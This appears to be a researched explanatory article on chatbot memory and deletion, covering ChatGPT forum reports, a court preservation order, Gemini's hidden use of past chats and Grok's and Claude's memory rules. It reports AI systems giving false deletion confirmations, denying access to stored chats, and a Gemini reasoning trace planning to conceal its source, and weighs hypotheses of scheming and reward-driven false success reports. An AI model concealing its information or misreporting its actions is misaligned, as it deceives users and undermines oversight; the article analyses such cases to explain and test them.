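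Knight Lee compared this to a conversation in which Gemini claimed to multiply two ten-digit numbers using "internal high-precision arithmetic" and gave a wrong product. In both cases, a chatbot reported an operation it had apparently not carried out. d_el_ez was not sure this explained the apparent cover-up, because it seemed to require ChatGPT to assume that the user was confused about memory, when the user was asking how memory actually worked. But a model that does not know how the service handles deletion is likely to confabulate even when a user asks for the truth.

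Chat-history memory, which had reached paying subscribers about five weeks earlier, could have supplied personal details even if the saved memories were gone. The seven examples matched saved entries that still existed, so chat-history memory isn't needed to explain them. It may explain the date, though, because the section on recent conversations contained the user's messages with timestamps. A new chat could therefore have included the request to clear the memories and its date.

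Rehberger saw a similar error when he asked ChatGPT for an overview of the context and it included "3 memory-wipe events". According to Embrace The Red, no such events existed, and ChatGPT had probably inferred them from recent chats in which he discussed memory. ChatGPT could have inferred "You cleared your memories on 5/17" in the same way. If it wrote this in the original chat, it needed only that conversation and the current date, which was in the system prompt Rehberger examined.

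If the user checked soon after the request, delayed updating would explain why the old entries were still visible. OpenAI now warns that deletions can take time to propagate. If delay was the cause, the entries should have disappeared later without further action, but the post does not report a second check. Delay would not explain why ChatGPT listed no entries yet gave examples that matched the real ones.

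Separate evidence indicates that ChatGPT's memory can fail without the model being at fault. OpenAI's status page records an incident in which memories went missing and the company restored them in stages. In *Memory Still Disabled Despite All Settings Being Correct*, a forum user reports that memory stopped working after they accidentally deleted every entry, although memory was switched on. This resembles the last of the LessWrong retries. Both faults left ChatGPT with too little memory, whereas in the original episode it kept memories it should have lost.

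d_el_ez proposed that ChatGPT had judged the memories too valuable to delete, kept them and hidden the fact. The post calls this instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals have reason to seek the same useful things, such as information. The user admitted that the evidence was not foolproof, but argued that scheming by AI models was already fairly likely and that this looked like an instance of it.

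The details do not fit this hypothesis well. ChatGPT revealed seven of the memories in the same conversation and acknowledged having memories as soon as the user opened a new chat. The user could also read the full list in the settings at any time. The post suggests that ChatGPT may have used chat-history memory to keep information secret from the user. But that memory's record of recent chats contained the user's messages but not ChatGPT's replies, so it was poorly suited to storing secret notes. Rehberger also thought that OpenAI updated at least some of the memory's other sections through a separate process. AI models may be capable of deception, but that does not make this episode an example of it.

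Knight Lee conceded that a weaker form of deception was possible. Training rewards a model for replies that people like. If the model cannot delete a memory, a convincing "Done" may earn a higher reward than admitting failure. Training could therefore produce false reports of success even if the model has no goal of keeping the memories. This form of deception is harder to rule out because the conversation could look just like confabulation.

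Most likely, the tool call deleted nothing and ChatGPT continued as though it had worked. OpenAI could test this by checking its logs for the exact text of the tool call, the memory software's response, the history of changes to the saved memories, and the full context behind each reply.

| Explanation | What the logs would show |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT saved a note instead of deleting | A call containing new text, and a new entry in the list |
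| The deletion request failed | A request to delete, then an error or no change to the list |
| The service updated slowly | A successful deletion, with old entries still reaching the settings page or new chats for a time |
| The details came from chat-history memory | The matching facts in the chat-history sections when ChatGPT wrote the examples |
| ChatGPT confabulated | The saved memories in the context when it listed none, and no clear report that the deletion had failed |
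| ChatGPT deceived the user | A clear report of failure before it claimed success, and ideally a reasoning trace that plans to hide this |

More than one row could be true. Even a report in ChatGPT's context that the deletion had failed would not prove deception either, since models sometimes overlook information they have. Repeated tests would help settle the motive. OpenAI could deliberately make deletion fail for some accounts with useful memories and others with trivial ones. If ChatGPT falsely claimed success much more often when the memories were useful, it would be more plausible that it wanted to keep them.

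The user might have found some of this evidence without OpenAI's help by exporting their ChatGPT data and looking for the entry from the "bio" tool. A vendor can also try to prevent false reports, as xAI does by telling Grok never to confirm a deletion.

### Denials on OpenAI's forum

Users of OpenAI's developer forum have described similar problems since before the April 2025 update. Most of these reports rest on one person's account, and some of the apparent contradictions have innocent explanations.

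In early 2025, users in the thread *ChatGPT Suddenly Forgot Everything* complained that new chats no longer used earlier information. One asked ChatGPT what had happened and quoted the reply: "I don’t actually have a persistent memory that carries over between separate conversations." ChatGPT added that this was intentional, to protect privacy. The saved memories feature had existed for about a year, and another user in the thread could still see their memories in the settings, although they had no effect.

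ChatGPT's reply may have been right about the context of that chat, but it was wrong about the product. ChatGPT probably confabulated the explanation about privacy, since the users' experiences point to a fault. Two of them found that in the first chat after they logged out and back in, ChatGPT remembered everything, but in the next chat it did not. Others suspected that ChatGPT was using a different model from the one they had selected. One said that only GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had access to long-term memory, so another model's denial could have been accurate about its own access.

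*GPT Recalls Information from Previous Conversations with Memory Off* (philo-sofa, 2025), a thread from around the start of March, gives a more detailed report. With memory off, the user opened a new chat and asked for a summary of "my Kernel theory of consciousness". ChatGPT described a theory in which self-awareness arises when a brain separates the self, the environment and the reaction to it. One of its examples was an animal that was high up, could see its prey and then jumped.

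The user said this was exactly their theory, with their own examples. When they asked how ChatGPT knew it, ChatGPT said it had drawn on the current conversation. That was false, because the conversation had contained only the theory's name. ChatGPT kept giving similar explanations until the user quoted its own answer back to it. It then agreed that it must have recalled an earlier chat, and suggested that it had misread the request as permission to do so.

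The summary is much better evidence than the confession, because a model would be unlikely to guess so many details from a name. However, the thread does not include the earlier conversation, so readers have to take the user's word that the details match. If the report is right, the service supplied old information despite the setting, and ChatGPT did not identify its source. Its final explanation about permission was another guess. Another participant asked Edwin Arbus, an OpenAI employee, whether the company was testing something or memory had a bug, but the thread shows no reply from him. OpenAI may have been running a test, since chat-history memory launched about five weeks later and a user in the other thread mentioned an alpha version of improved memory.

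The evidence is much weaker in *Explicitly lying about accessing previous chat data*, a complaint about GPT-4o. ChatGPT had denied access to earlier chats. The user claimed to have disproved this by getting it to produce summaries, identification codes and direct web addresses, "if I tell it the domain structure". But a language model can invent an address that follows a pattern the user has just given it. The user would have needed to show that the addresses opened the right conversations.

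After OpenAI launched chat-history memory, ChatGPT disputed the company's description of it. A paying subscriber in the forum thread *ChatGPT can now reference all past conversations* (2025) asked it to retrieve all their discussions of a computing project, and it said it could not. When the subscriber gave it a link to the announcement, ChatGPT replied that OpenAI's claim was "not technically true" and that it could use only the current chat and explicitly saved facts. It then drafted a corrected announcement, in which the main new feature was a visual organiser for projects.

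ChatGPT was partly right, because according to Embrace The Red it could not search a user's history at the time. Rehberger tested it three times with very specific conversations from about a year earlier, and it could not recall any of them. But ChatGPT was wrong to say that the service supplied nothing beyond saved facts, because the summaries and recent messages that Rehberger found came from past chats. It is unknown whether the subscriber's own chat contained such material. Another user in the thread had discussed villages on the river Anduin in *The Lord of the Rings*, and ChatGPT later brought up the Anduin in a historical project about a German city on the Main.

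The correct part of ChatGPT's answer soon went out of date. TechRadar's *After today's big memory upgrade, ChatGPT can now remember conversations* (2026) describes a January 2026 update that let subscribers retrieve chats from a year earlier and follow links to them. After the update, a model trained on accounts like Rehberger's could produce false denials of this ability.

Other users reported that deleted information came back. In *CRITICAL PRIVACY BUG*, a user says they deleted a detailed personal profile in the settings and told ChatGPT to erase everything, but new chats produced the whole profile again. The user blamed a cache on OpenAI's servers but does not mention deleting the original chats, and the service may have rebuilt the profile from those. A user in *Understanding How ChatGPT Handles Context Across Conversations* reports deleting all memories and all chats, turning memory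 off, logging out, and turning memory back on. ChatGPT could still tell them "all sorts of personal information".

A delay in deletion can explain the second report more easily than leftover chats can, because OpenAI may take up to 30 days to delete what it has derived from past conversations. Neither user describes repeating the test a month later. Controlled audits, such as the one by Jarin and colleagues, have since measured what chatbots recall after deletion.

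Someone signing as Mark G., apparently an OpenAI employee, responded to some complaints about the 2026 memory summary in *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a thread started by Deltarune. He said the summary was not meant to replace saved memories. He later acknowledged that the new design seemed to be causing confusion about what ChatGPT remembers, and said he had passed the complaints on.

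OpenAI's support service also gave at least one user a wrong or incomplete account of the settings. In *Restore “Reference Chat History” Toggle When Using Saved Memories*, several people report that the separate switch for chat history had disappeared. Support told one of them that it was still available, but days after the user sent screenshots, support said that there appeared to be an issue. Another user suspected that an AI had written the reply. Whoever wrote the first answer seems to have described how the product was supposed to work without checking that user's account.

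### The court order to keep deleted chats

A US court changed what happened to deleted chats four days before the date ChatGPT gave for the clearing of the LessWrong user's memories. The New York Times and other news organisations were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted ChatGPT's outputs as possible evidence. In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang declined to make OpenAI preserve all of them, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted to delete. OpenAI objected, citing users' wishes and privacy laws, and did not say in its later replies whether it would save this data without an order.

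On 13 May 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law might require it (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, 2025). On 26 June, a district judge refused OpenAI's request to reconsider the order, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

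OpenAI's chief operating officer explained the order to users on 5 June in *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands*. The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and many customers who used OpenAI's models through its programming interface, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu (Lightcap, 2025). The company stored the data separately and limited access to a small legal and security team.

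If a Plus subscriber had asked ChatGPT in early April 2025 what would happen to a chat they deleted that day, "OpenAI will remove it from its systems within 30 days" would have been a fair summary of the policy. By late May the same answer was false, although neither the model nor the user's settings had changed. The user could not see the difference because the chat still disappeared from their history immediately. ChatGPT could have given the right answer only if it had searched the web or OpenAI had added information about the change to its context.

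The order could also make an earlier answer false. A chat that a user deleted in late April might still have been awaiting permanent deletion when the order came on 13 May, in which case OpenAI had to keep it. This is probably why OpenAI describes the preserved data as dating from April to September 2025.

The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) ended OpenAI's general duty to preserve newly deleted chats as of 26 September. The company still had to keep the data it had already preserved, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. It also agreed to keep preserving data from accounts linked to website domains listed by the news organisations. The correct answer to whether OpenAI still held a deleted chat therefore depended on when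 the user deleted it, where they were when they wrote it, and which account they used.

In a separate dispute, the court required OpenAI to give the Times access to a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, the company complied after losing an appeal, but first put the chats through a process meant to remove or mask personal information.

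## Gemini's denial that it knew a user's past chats

In November 2025, the developer Jaka Jancar published a blog post titled *I caught Google Gemini using my data and then covering it up*. As in the ChatGPT cases, Gemini appeared to use stored information and then gave a misleading account of it. But Jancar could also open Gemini's reasoning trace, which contained what looked like a plan to hide the source.

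### The Alembic conversation

Jancar asked Gemini "a pretty basic developer question", according to *Developer Discovers Google Gemini Accessing Personal Context Data*, a summary of his post with excerpts. At the end of its answer, Gemini mentioned that he had previously used Alembic, a tool for managing changes to a database's structure. When he asked about this, Gemini denied having access to personal information.

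Jancar then clicked "Show thinking" and found a reasoning trace he described as "absolutely wild". Commenters on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, quoted parts of it in a thread that the site frontpage reproduces. In those parts, Gemini wrote, "I cannot divulge the source of my knowledge or confirm/deny its existence." The quoted parts also included a plan to acknowledge only information from the current conversation and to give an apologetic explanation that revealed nothing Gemini "should not know".

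By the time he wrote the post, Jancar had learned about Personal Context, the Google feature that lets Gemini draw on past chats. He called the feature great, but the concealment bothered him, and he asked why Gemini had instructions not to reveal that the feature existed.

The remark about Alembic is weaker evidence of memory than an obscure detail would be. Many Python programmers use the tool, so a model might mention it in any database answer, and language models sometimes invent a shared past with a user. However, Jancar accepted the remark as true, and a plan to acknowledge only the current conversation makes little sense unless Gemini had information from somewhere else. Past chats are the most likely source, though Jancar could also have asked Gemini to save the fact, since the Personal Context settings covered saved information too.

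### What Google had told users

Google had announced the feature three months earlier, in August. Since February 2025, subscribers had been able to ask Gemini to look up an old conversation. With the new setting, Gemini would pick up details from past chats without being asked and apply them when they seemed useful. In Google's example, someone who has discussed a comic book asks for birthday party ideas, and Gemini suggests one based on their favourite character. A mention of Alembic at the end of a programming answer is the same kind of personalisation.

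Users could turn the feature off in the settings, under "Personal context", then "Your past chats with Gemini". It was on by default, so people could have it without having heard of it, as Jancar apparently did.

Sources disagree about who had the feature that autumn. 9to5Google's *Gemini app rolling out ‘Temporary Chat’ and ‘personal context’* (2025) reported a launch for free and paid users, starting with the Gemini 2.5 Pro model in some countries. But when the setting reached all users in Canada in 2026, Google described the 2025 launch as one for paying subscribers. 9to5Google's *Gemini app rolling out ‘Past Chats’ personalization to free users* (2026) also described it that way when it reported that free users worldwide were starting to get the feature in February 2026.

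One Hacker News commenter could not find the switch on Gemini's website or in its mobile app. The commenter had a work account, and another user, gruez, pointed out that Google's help page listed work and school accounts as excluded. The page also listed people under 18 and anyone in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK as excluded.

Google had described ways to tell whether Gemini had used a person's history. Citron wrote in February 2025 that Gemini "may indicate" this among the sources shown with a reply. On an undated product page, Google promises that the thinking model will summarise how Gemini personalises its responses. In another version of the page, Google calls this summary a "full outline" that can show whether the data came from saved information, past chats or search history.

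Google has since encouraged users to ask Gemini what information it used. 9to5Google's February 2026 report gives "Did you use any info from past chats" as a follow-up that users can type. Google's *Personal Intelligence*, a page about a broader feature that also draws on services such as Gmail and YouTube, says Gemini will try to explain what it used, and that users can ask if it does not.

When Jancar asked, Gemini denied knowing his past chats, but he then opened its thinking and found a reason to disbelieve the denial. Google had publicised the feature, so the company is unlikely to have wanted to keep it secret. But a false denial matters more when the vendor tells users they can check what the chatbot has used by asking it.

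### Why Gemini might have hidden the source

An instruction that Gemini applied too broadly would explain the trace well. Google has a sensible reason to stop Gemini from citing the source of every personal detail. Gruez imagined asking what dog food to buy and getting an answer that began "according to your `user_context`, you have a husky". Commenters used `user_context` to mean the block of text that apparently supplies Gemini with its memories.

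Another commenter, roywiggins, suggested that the system prompt might contain an instruction never to mention this block unless the user brings it up. Jancar had asked about Gemini's previous reply without using the technical term, so Gemini may not have treated his question as bringing up the block. It would then have applied the ban on naming the block to admitting that it had any memories. Snap's 2023 instruction to My AI not to mention a user's location unless it was relevant may have gone wrong in the same way.

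If roywiggins is right, Gemini should disclose more when a user names the `user_context` block, and the thread offers a little support for this. The commenter spijdar reported that Gemini, when asked directly about the block, often offered to remove things from it. On another occasion, Gemini refused to show spijdar the whole block but confirmed that it existed, comparing the hidden part to a kitchen's prep notes.

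Other commenters thought Google might be trying to make Gemini tactful. If someone asked it a question with other people in the room, the reply could reveal their suicidal thoughts or their plans to leave a partner. People also paste Gemini's answers into messages and documents. These are good reasons for discretion, but they do not explain the denial very well. Alembic is hardly a sensitive subject, and Gemini had already mentioned it. Tact could have been a reason to leave the tool out of the first answer, but not to mislead Jancar about the source afterwards.

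Several people called the episode a bug. One suggested that the service still gave the model a user's memories when memory was off, but told it not to use them. Gruez replied that nothing in the post suggested Jancar had turned memory off. An overbroad instruction could also count as a bug in a looser sense, if Google wanted discreet personalisation and the instruction led to a false denial.

The commenter mpoteat accused Gemini of purposefully lying. mpoteat argued that the service had given Gemini conflicting instructions, because the memories were in the context and would inevitably influence the reply, but Gemini was not supposed to refer to them or reveal that they existed. Another user objected that language models do not "know" anything and so cannot lie.

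Jancar wrote that he had not meant to imply that Google was covering anything up, "but Gemini in this specific conversation clearly was." His claim about Gemini is easier to defend than the claim that ChatGPT deliberately kept a user's memories in May 2025, because Gemini wrote down an intention to withhold the source and then withheld it.

Even so, the intention may have been part of a role. The commenter spanktank35 suggested that Jancar's question had put Gemini in a scenario where it appeared to have done something malicious. A character who has just been caught might plausibly keep hiding things, and Gemini may have continued the conversation as that character would. Knight Lee thought ChatGPT had done something similar with its empty list of memories.

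One participant asked for a candid explanation from Google, but nobody in the thread answered on the company's behalf. Google appears to have made no public statement about the case, so the exact instructions in Jancar's chat are still unknown outside the company. Its published comments are about the feature in general, such as a spokesperson's statement when Personal Context launched that users could turn it on or off at any time, according to ChannelNews' *Google’s Gemini Gingerly Rolls Out Better Memory*.

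### What a reasoning trace can show

A model's reasoning trace is part of the text it uses to write its answer, so a sentence in the trace such as "I cannot divulge the source" can make a denial more likely, just as a sentence in the user's message could. Jancar's discovery is therefore evidence about the cause of Gemini's answer.

The model generates the trace in the same way as any other text and can make things up in it, so the trace isn't proof. Some traces resemble a character's inner monologue more than a record of how a program reached its output. When a Hacker News user asked Gemini why a rabbit liked to sit in one spot on the lawn, its trace described "noticing a fluffy new resident" and called it a charming sight, although Gemini could not see the lawn. Willison (2025) quoted another trace, from a chat in which Gemini was reviewing feedback on its code. In it, Gemini suggested that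 Claude had written the feedback, because it was "too smugly accurate to be ChatGPT", and then that Gemini itself might have written it.

Jancar's trace is good evidence that Gemini had information from outside the conversation, particularly since Gemini had already brought up Alembic. It is weaker evidence that Google had forbidden Gemini to reveal its memories. Developers often train models to keep their system prompts confidential, and Gemini could have extended that habit to its memories without being instructed to. A model can also refer to a rule that does not exist.

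The trace is even weaker evidence that such a rule caused the denial. Google could investigate this by restoring the exact context of Jancar's chat and generating the reply many times with and without the rule. If Gemini denied having the information in 70 of 100 replies with the rule and 5 of 100 without it, the rule would be responsible for most of the denials. Google could also keep the rule but delete the sentence about not divulging the source from the trace before the model wrote its answer. If the rate of denials stayed the same, that sentence had made little difference.

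Outsiders cannot edit Gemini's context in this way, but they can now run a simpler test. A 2026 Google help page describes a "Try without personalization" option, which regenerates a reply without using personal information. If Alembic kept appearing in the personalised replies and never in the others, memory would almost certainly be the source, though the test would not explain why Gemini denied knowing the user's past chats.

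It is also unclear whether Jancar was reading the original trace. Google's product page describes the thinking model's account of its personalisation as a summary. If "Show thinking" gave him a shortened version of the trace, a word such as "divulge" may not have appeared in the original.

### A request to forget, kept as an instruction

In the same thread, spijdar posted what appeared to be part of Gemini's memory block. Nobody has confirmed it is genuine, and when spijdar tried again a few hours later, Gemini refused to show it. The block was almost 3,000 words long and contained more than 30 detailed facts going back months, including spijdar's plan to install the NetBSD operating system on a small computer. A user can check such facts against their own chats, and a model would be unlikely to guess so many of them. The instructions around the facts are harder to verify, because spijdar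 had nothing to compare them with.

According to the posted text, the block began with messages the user had typed in recent, unrelated conversations, which Gemini was not to quote, summarise or use to justify a response. If Jancar's chat included the same instruction, that would explain his experience. An old message about Alembic could have influenced the first answer, and when he asked about it, Gemini would not have been allowed to give that message as the reason.

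The text also instructed Gemini to treat a topic as permanently inaccessible if the old messages included an order to forget it, even when the user asked about it again. Gemini could cite a "prior user instruction" when it refused, but it was not to repeat the information or the request to forget it. Spijdar concluded that asking Gemini to forget a fact only added a note to the prompt.

Suppose the woman with the nut allergy told Gemini to forget about it. If spijdar is right, her request would stay in the material the service supplies to new chats. The request names the allergy, so each reminder not to mention it would also give Gemini the information. If Gemini told her it had erased the information, this would be a false deletion report, but the absence of later mentions would seem to confirm it. She might find out only if Gemini used the information anyway and left the nuts out of a recipe.

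Gruez was not convinced, because the instructions did not mention deletion and the labels attached to each fact could have had another purpose, such as keeping embarrassing medical details out of replies. Gruez thought a better test would be to delete the information through the app and see whether it was still in the block. This is a fair objection. The posted text mentions a separate summary of the past year's conversations, which the service updates when a user deletes a chat. Deleting a chat may therefore remove information that remains after a user asks Gemini to forget it.

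Spijdar replied that the app's controls were too blunt. Users could delete whole conversations or turn off the memory of past chats, but they could not remove one fact that had come up in several conversations and keep the rest. Gemini seemed to offer that option when a user told it to forget something, and a person who relied on this might never delete the conversations.

Google has since added finer controls. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) describes a memory summary that eligible users can read, edit and delete from. Google tells them to delete a past chat if they don't want Gemini to use information from it. It also warns that Gemini may use sensitive information from chats for personalisation. The text spijdar posted described a filtering step that excluded conversations about mental health crises, so either Google has changed the system or the filter covers only some kinds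 of sensitive information.

A fact can also come from another Google service. If the woman's allergy is in both an old chat and an email that Gemini can search, she has to delete the chat and disconnect Gmail, according to the 2026 help page. If she deletes the email instead of disconnecting Gmail, the deletion may take days to affect Gemini.

### The deleted chat and Gemini's confession

Three months before Jancar's post, another user had persuaded Gemini to admit to a privacy failure. In *The Gemini Conversational Privacy Incident*, McGee (2025) describes mentioning a topic from an earlier chat that he had deleted. Gemini responded with specific details he recognised from that chat. When he challenged this, Gemini replied that deleted chats were gone and that it could retrieve information only within "a single, continuous chat session."

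After McGee pointed out the contradiction, Gemini eventually agreed and said that "the data was not purged as it should have been", which it called a failure of the system's design. McGee presented this as the root cause, writing that the information had remained in a temporary memory cache and that the delete button had not worked as intended.

He published this on 7 August 2025, six days before Google announced Personal Context, so the feature is unlikely to be the explanation. But some users could already ask Gemini to look up old chats. An undated copy of Google's *Save info & reference past chats in Gemini Apps* lists the requirements: a personal account with a paid plan, a chat in English, and Gemini Apps Activity switched on. The copy seems to predate Personal Context, since it uses the old name for the settings page, "Saved info". A user could trigger the lookup by mentioning the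 topic of an old conversation, as McGee had done.

McGee does not say which plan he had. If his account met the requirements, Gemini was wrong to say that it could retrieve information only within one chat, regardless of what happened to the deleted conversation. If he was using the free version, that statement may have been correct. If so, Gemini either got the details from another source or guessed them.

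Without the details, it is hard to judge how likely a guess was. If McGee had said "that trip to Japan we discussed", a model could easily have guessed Kyoto and cherry blossom, but the name of his cousin's guesthouse would have been much harder to guess. The information could also have come from a second chat on the same subject that he had not deleted, or from something he had asked Gemini to save. McGee does not say how much time had passed, so the deletion may not yet have taken effect. The deletion system may also have been faulty.

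Gemini's confession does not help to choose between these explanations. Nothing in the post suggests that the model could inspect Google's servers or see a record of the deletion. Its argument relied on McGee's account that the details came from the deleted chat: if it could refer to them, the data must still exist. That follows only if McGee was right about their source, which is the point in doubt.

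The confession also came after McGee had pressed Gemini about its contradictory answers. Chatbots tend to agree with users and apologise to them, and one Hacker News commenter observed that language models will even apologise for their part in grand conspiracies that do not exist. A confession made under this kind of pressure can be weak evidence. For example, suppose Gemini confesses in 90 of 100 such conversations where a deletion has failed and in 80 of 100 where it has worked. Someone who thought failure and success equally likely before the confession should then raise their estimate of the chance of failure only from 50% to about 53% (90 out of 170).

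Gemini's admission is weaker evidence than a person's would be. Someone who admits a fault usually knows what happened and has something to lose by saying so, and neither is true of Gemini. An admission from Google would be strong evidence, since the company has the records and would be harmed by admitting fault. But Gemini does not speak for the company. Google's *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* warns that the chatbot's responses do not represent Google's views and that users should not attribute them to it. Google appears to have made no public statement about McGee's case.

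McGee could have looked for a "Previous chats" label among the sources at the bottom of Gemini's reply, although that label is not always right. A better test would be to tell Gemini that he owns a boat called Marzipan Thunder, delete the chat, and later ask for the boat's name in a new chat. If Gemini answered correctly and he had not mentioned the boat anywhere else, the information must have survived the deletion. Repeating the question over several weeks would show whether the cause was a delay in deletion or a lasting fault.

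Gemini's assurance that a deleted chat "is deleted" was probably too simple, even if the delete button worked. According to Google's 2026 privacy notice, the company keeps human-reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes their activity. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers, so these copies are unlikely to be the source of the details McGee saw. But if the same policy applied in August 2025, Google may still have had the conversation.

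### "A fresh slate"

In the Google AI developer forum thread *Flash 3 not able to remember the previous queries chats.s in*, a third user, Rohit_Nagpal, complained that Gemini could not recall earlier conversations. He had given it a lab report to summarise and then asked about the report in a new chat. Gemini replied that each session typically starts fresh for privacy and security, but that it could sometimes use past chats if "Personal Context" was on. He looked for this setting but could not find it.

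As a small experiment, he then asked Gemini why the sky is blue, opened a new chat, and asked whether it remembered the conversation. Gemini replied that it had no access to his chat history and that every new chat was "a fresh slate for me."

This may well have been true for his account. The thread is undated, but someone replying to him wrote that the memory feature was not available in Gemini Live, the voice version. 9to5Google's *Gemini Live can now access your past chats Memory, Connected Apps info* (2026) reported in June that this had changed, so the exchange probably took place before then. If Nagpal was a free user and wrote before the wider release in February 2026, he may not have had the feature at all. A work account or residence in an excluded country would also explain the missing setting.

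Alternatively, Nagpal may have been looking for an outdated name. Google announced in *Make the switch* that it was renaming "past chats" to "memory", and it rolled out the change in spring 2026. According to Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*, the setting was called "Memory" when the feature reached the UK, on a page still called "Personal context". If Nagpal had the feature under a new name, Gemini's statement was false about the product and at best true of the context in that chat.

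The people who answered Nagpal appear to have been forum staff, though the thread does not identify them. One tried his prompt and got the same denial, but did not get it with a different prompt. If Gemini recalled an old chat in response to the second prompt, then memory was working on the tester's account and the "fresh slate" answer was false there. This is likely but unconfirmed, because the reply does not include the second prompt or describe the result. The test also does not establish whether memory was working on Nagpal's account, and he declined to share links to his chats.

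For comparison, Nagpal asked Perplexity, an AI search service, the same two questions he had asked Gemini. It replied that it could retrieve earlier conversations, such as the "blue sky" discussion from earlier that day. He took this as proof that it remembered, but he had mentioned the blue sky in his question, and the rest of the answer was mostly a general description of Perplexity's memory. He could have tested both services more fairly by asking each what he had discussed with it that morning, without naming the subject.

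## What xAI and Anthropic tell Grok and Claude to say about memory

Nobody outside Google knows which instructions led Gemini to deny that it knew Jancar's past chats. xAI and Anthropic have published system prompts, and users have saved copies of parts that the companies left out. xAI forbade Grok to make certain claims about its memory. Anthropic lets Claude make such claims, but its apps show users some of what Claude does with their old conversations and let them read what it has saved.

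### Grok's memory rules

On 27 April 2025, ten days after xAI launched Grok's memory, a user of the code-sharing site GitHub, phrawzty (2025), in *Grok (x.ai) prompt [2025-04-27]*, posted what appeared to be the system prompt of Grok 3. The prompt tells Grok that it can access details of the user's earlier conversations. If a user asks Grok to forget something, Grok should explain that the user can click the book icon under a message that refers to an old chat and pick that chat from a menu, or turn memory off under "Data Controls" in the settings. Grok should "assume all chats will be saved to memory" and "NEVER confirm to the user" that it has changed or forgotten a memory, or that it won't save one.

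One sentence in the copy describes Grok's Think Mode as "Houdini activated", so Grok may have garbled a word while reproducing its instructions. But the memory rules are almost certainly genuine, because xAI published them itself when it put its prompts in a public GitHub repository in mid-May 2025. The same ban appears in the Chinese translation in Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版,Chat、Search、DeepSearch 全功能通通带回家!* (2025).

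The published file is a template that the service fills in differently for different chats. Grok receives the memory rules only when the condition "enable_memory" is true. Another translation, by 大林AI (2025), shows a second condition inside the first, under which Grok describes the book-icon menu if it is available and otherwise tells users to delete the related conversation. A copy of the prompt from 4 May, in leaked-system-prompts' *Grok 3 System Prompt* (2025), has no memory rules in its list of tools, as one would expect if the user whose chat it came from had no memory feature.

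xAI's current instructions to Grok are harder to establish. In July 2025, Willison noticed that the published prompts, which xAI was updating by hand, lacked a line blamed for antisemitic posts by Grok. A Grok 4 prompt he saved that month has no memory rules in its list of tools, and it is unclear why (simonw, 2025). By September 2026, the company's GitHub page, now under the name SpaceXAI, showed no changes to the prompts since 18 November 2025. Grok 4.6 came out in August 2026 and still offers memory across chats, according to AI Toolbox's *50 Best Grok Prompts for 2026 (Copy and Paste)*, but the published prompts are too old to show which memory rules it receives.

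Other websites have added their own errors. Mintlify's *Grok 3* reproduces the rules, but its summary adds that Grok does not proactively store passwords, financial details or government IDs. Nothing in the prompt text on the same page supports this, and the instruction to assume every chat is saved suggests the opposite. Grok can search the web, so it could repeat the claim to a user who asks.

### A request to forget a diagnosis

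Suppose a man tells Grok on Monday that he has type 2 diabetes. On Friday, he asks for breakfast ideas in a new chat, and Grok recommends eggs over sweetened cereal because of his diabetes. He then tells Grok to forget his diagnosis.

Without the rule, Grok could easily reply, "Done, I've removed it from my memory." The captured prompt mentions no tool for deleting memories, so nothing would have changed, and a week later Grok might adjust a dinner recipe for the same reason. This would be a false deletion report like the one ChatGPT apparently made in May 2025. With the rule, Grok tells him to click the book icon under the breakfast message and select Monday's chat, without claiming to have forgotten anything.

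The rule also covers promises. If the man had begun on Monday with "Don't save this, but...", Grok might have agreed, and he might have mentioned the diagnosis only because it had agreed. A false promise can do more harm than a false deletion report because it can affect what a person decides to disclose.

Grok's advice is accurate, but following it may not remove the diagnosis. Friday's chat now mentions diabetes too, both in the breakfast advice and in the man's request to forget it. The menu lists only chats that Grok could see when it wrote that reply, so he may not be able to select Friday's chat until a later reply refers to it. The menu described in the prompt also shows much less than Grok's account claimed in a launch post quoted by LatestLY (2025): "you can see exactly what Grok knows".

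The man could delete both conversations instead. In a consumer FAQ from May 2025, xAI (2025) said that it would then remove them from its systems within 30 days, unless it had separated them from his account or had to keep them for safety, security or legal reasons. A separate setting let xAI personalise Grok with a user's activity on X, so if he had posted there about living with diabetes, the post might still influence Grok after both chats were gone.

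The instruction to assume that every chat is saved could cause the reverse error. If the man had turned memory off and asked whether Grok would remember his diagnosis, a model following this instruction would wrongly answer yes. That is safer than a false promise to forget, but it might discourage him from asking a useful question about his health, or convince him that turning memory off doesn't work.

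xAI's template avoids this problem if "enable_memory" follows the user's switch, as its name suggests. However, the ban on false confirmations then disappears along with the other memory rules. If the man turned memory off on Friday and asked on Saturday whether Grok had erased his diagnosis, Grok would have no instructions on the subject. It could say yes while both chats were still in his history.

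The prompt gives no reason for the ban. Willison (2025) suggested in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* that a system prompt can often be read as a list of things the model used to do before the vendor told it not to. By that logic, Grok had been confirming deletions that never happened. But xAI could also have added the ban before this occurred, since users were likely to ask Grok to forget things and it apparently couldn't.

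### Claude's searches and saved topics

When Anthropic added memory for Claude's subscribers in August 2025, users could see when Claude used it. *Claude Memory* (Willison, 2025), drawing on an analysis by Shlok Khemani, described two tools, one that searched the user's past conversations for a subject and one that fetched recent conversations. Claude began each chat with no information about the user, and each tool call appeared in the conversation. ChatGPT's chat-history memory didn't show users when it was being used. Willison preferred Claude's design because he wanted to know what was going into the context.

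When Willison asked Claude to list its tools in April 2026, the list still included the tool for searching past chats. Anthropic says on its current help page that searches appear as tool calls and that Claude's references to old chats link to the originals. Only paid plans include the search.

In September and October 2025, Anthropic introduced a memory feature that gave Claude a summary of the user's chats in addition to searches. The service updated the summary every 24 hours and supplied it to each new chat outside a project, so Claude could use information from an old conversation without a visible search. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, separate entries that Claude reads and updates during conversations replaced the summary on 10 July 2026.

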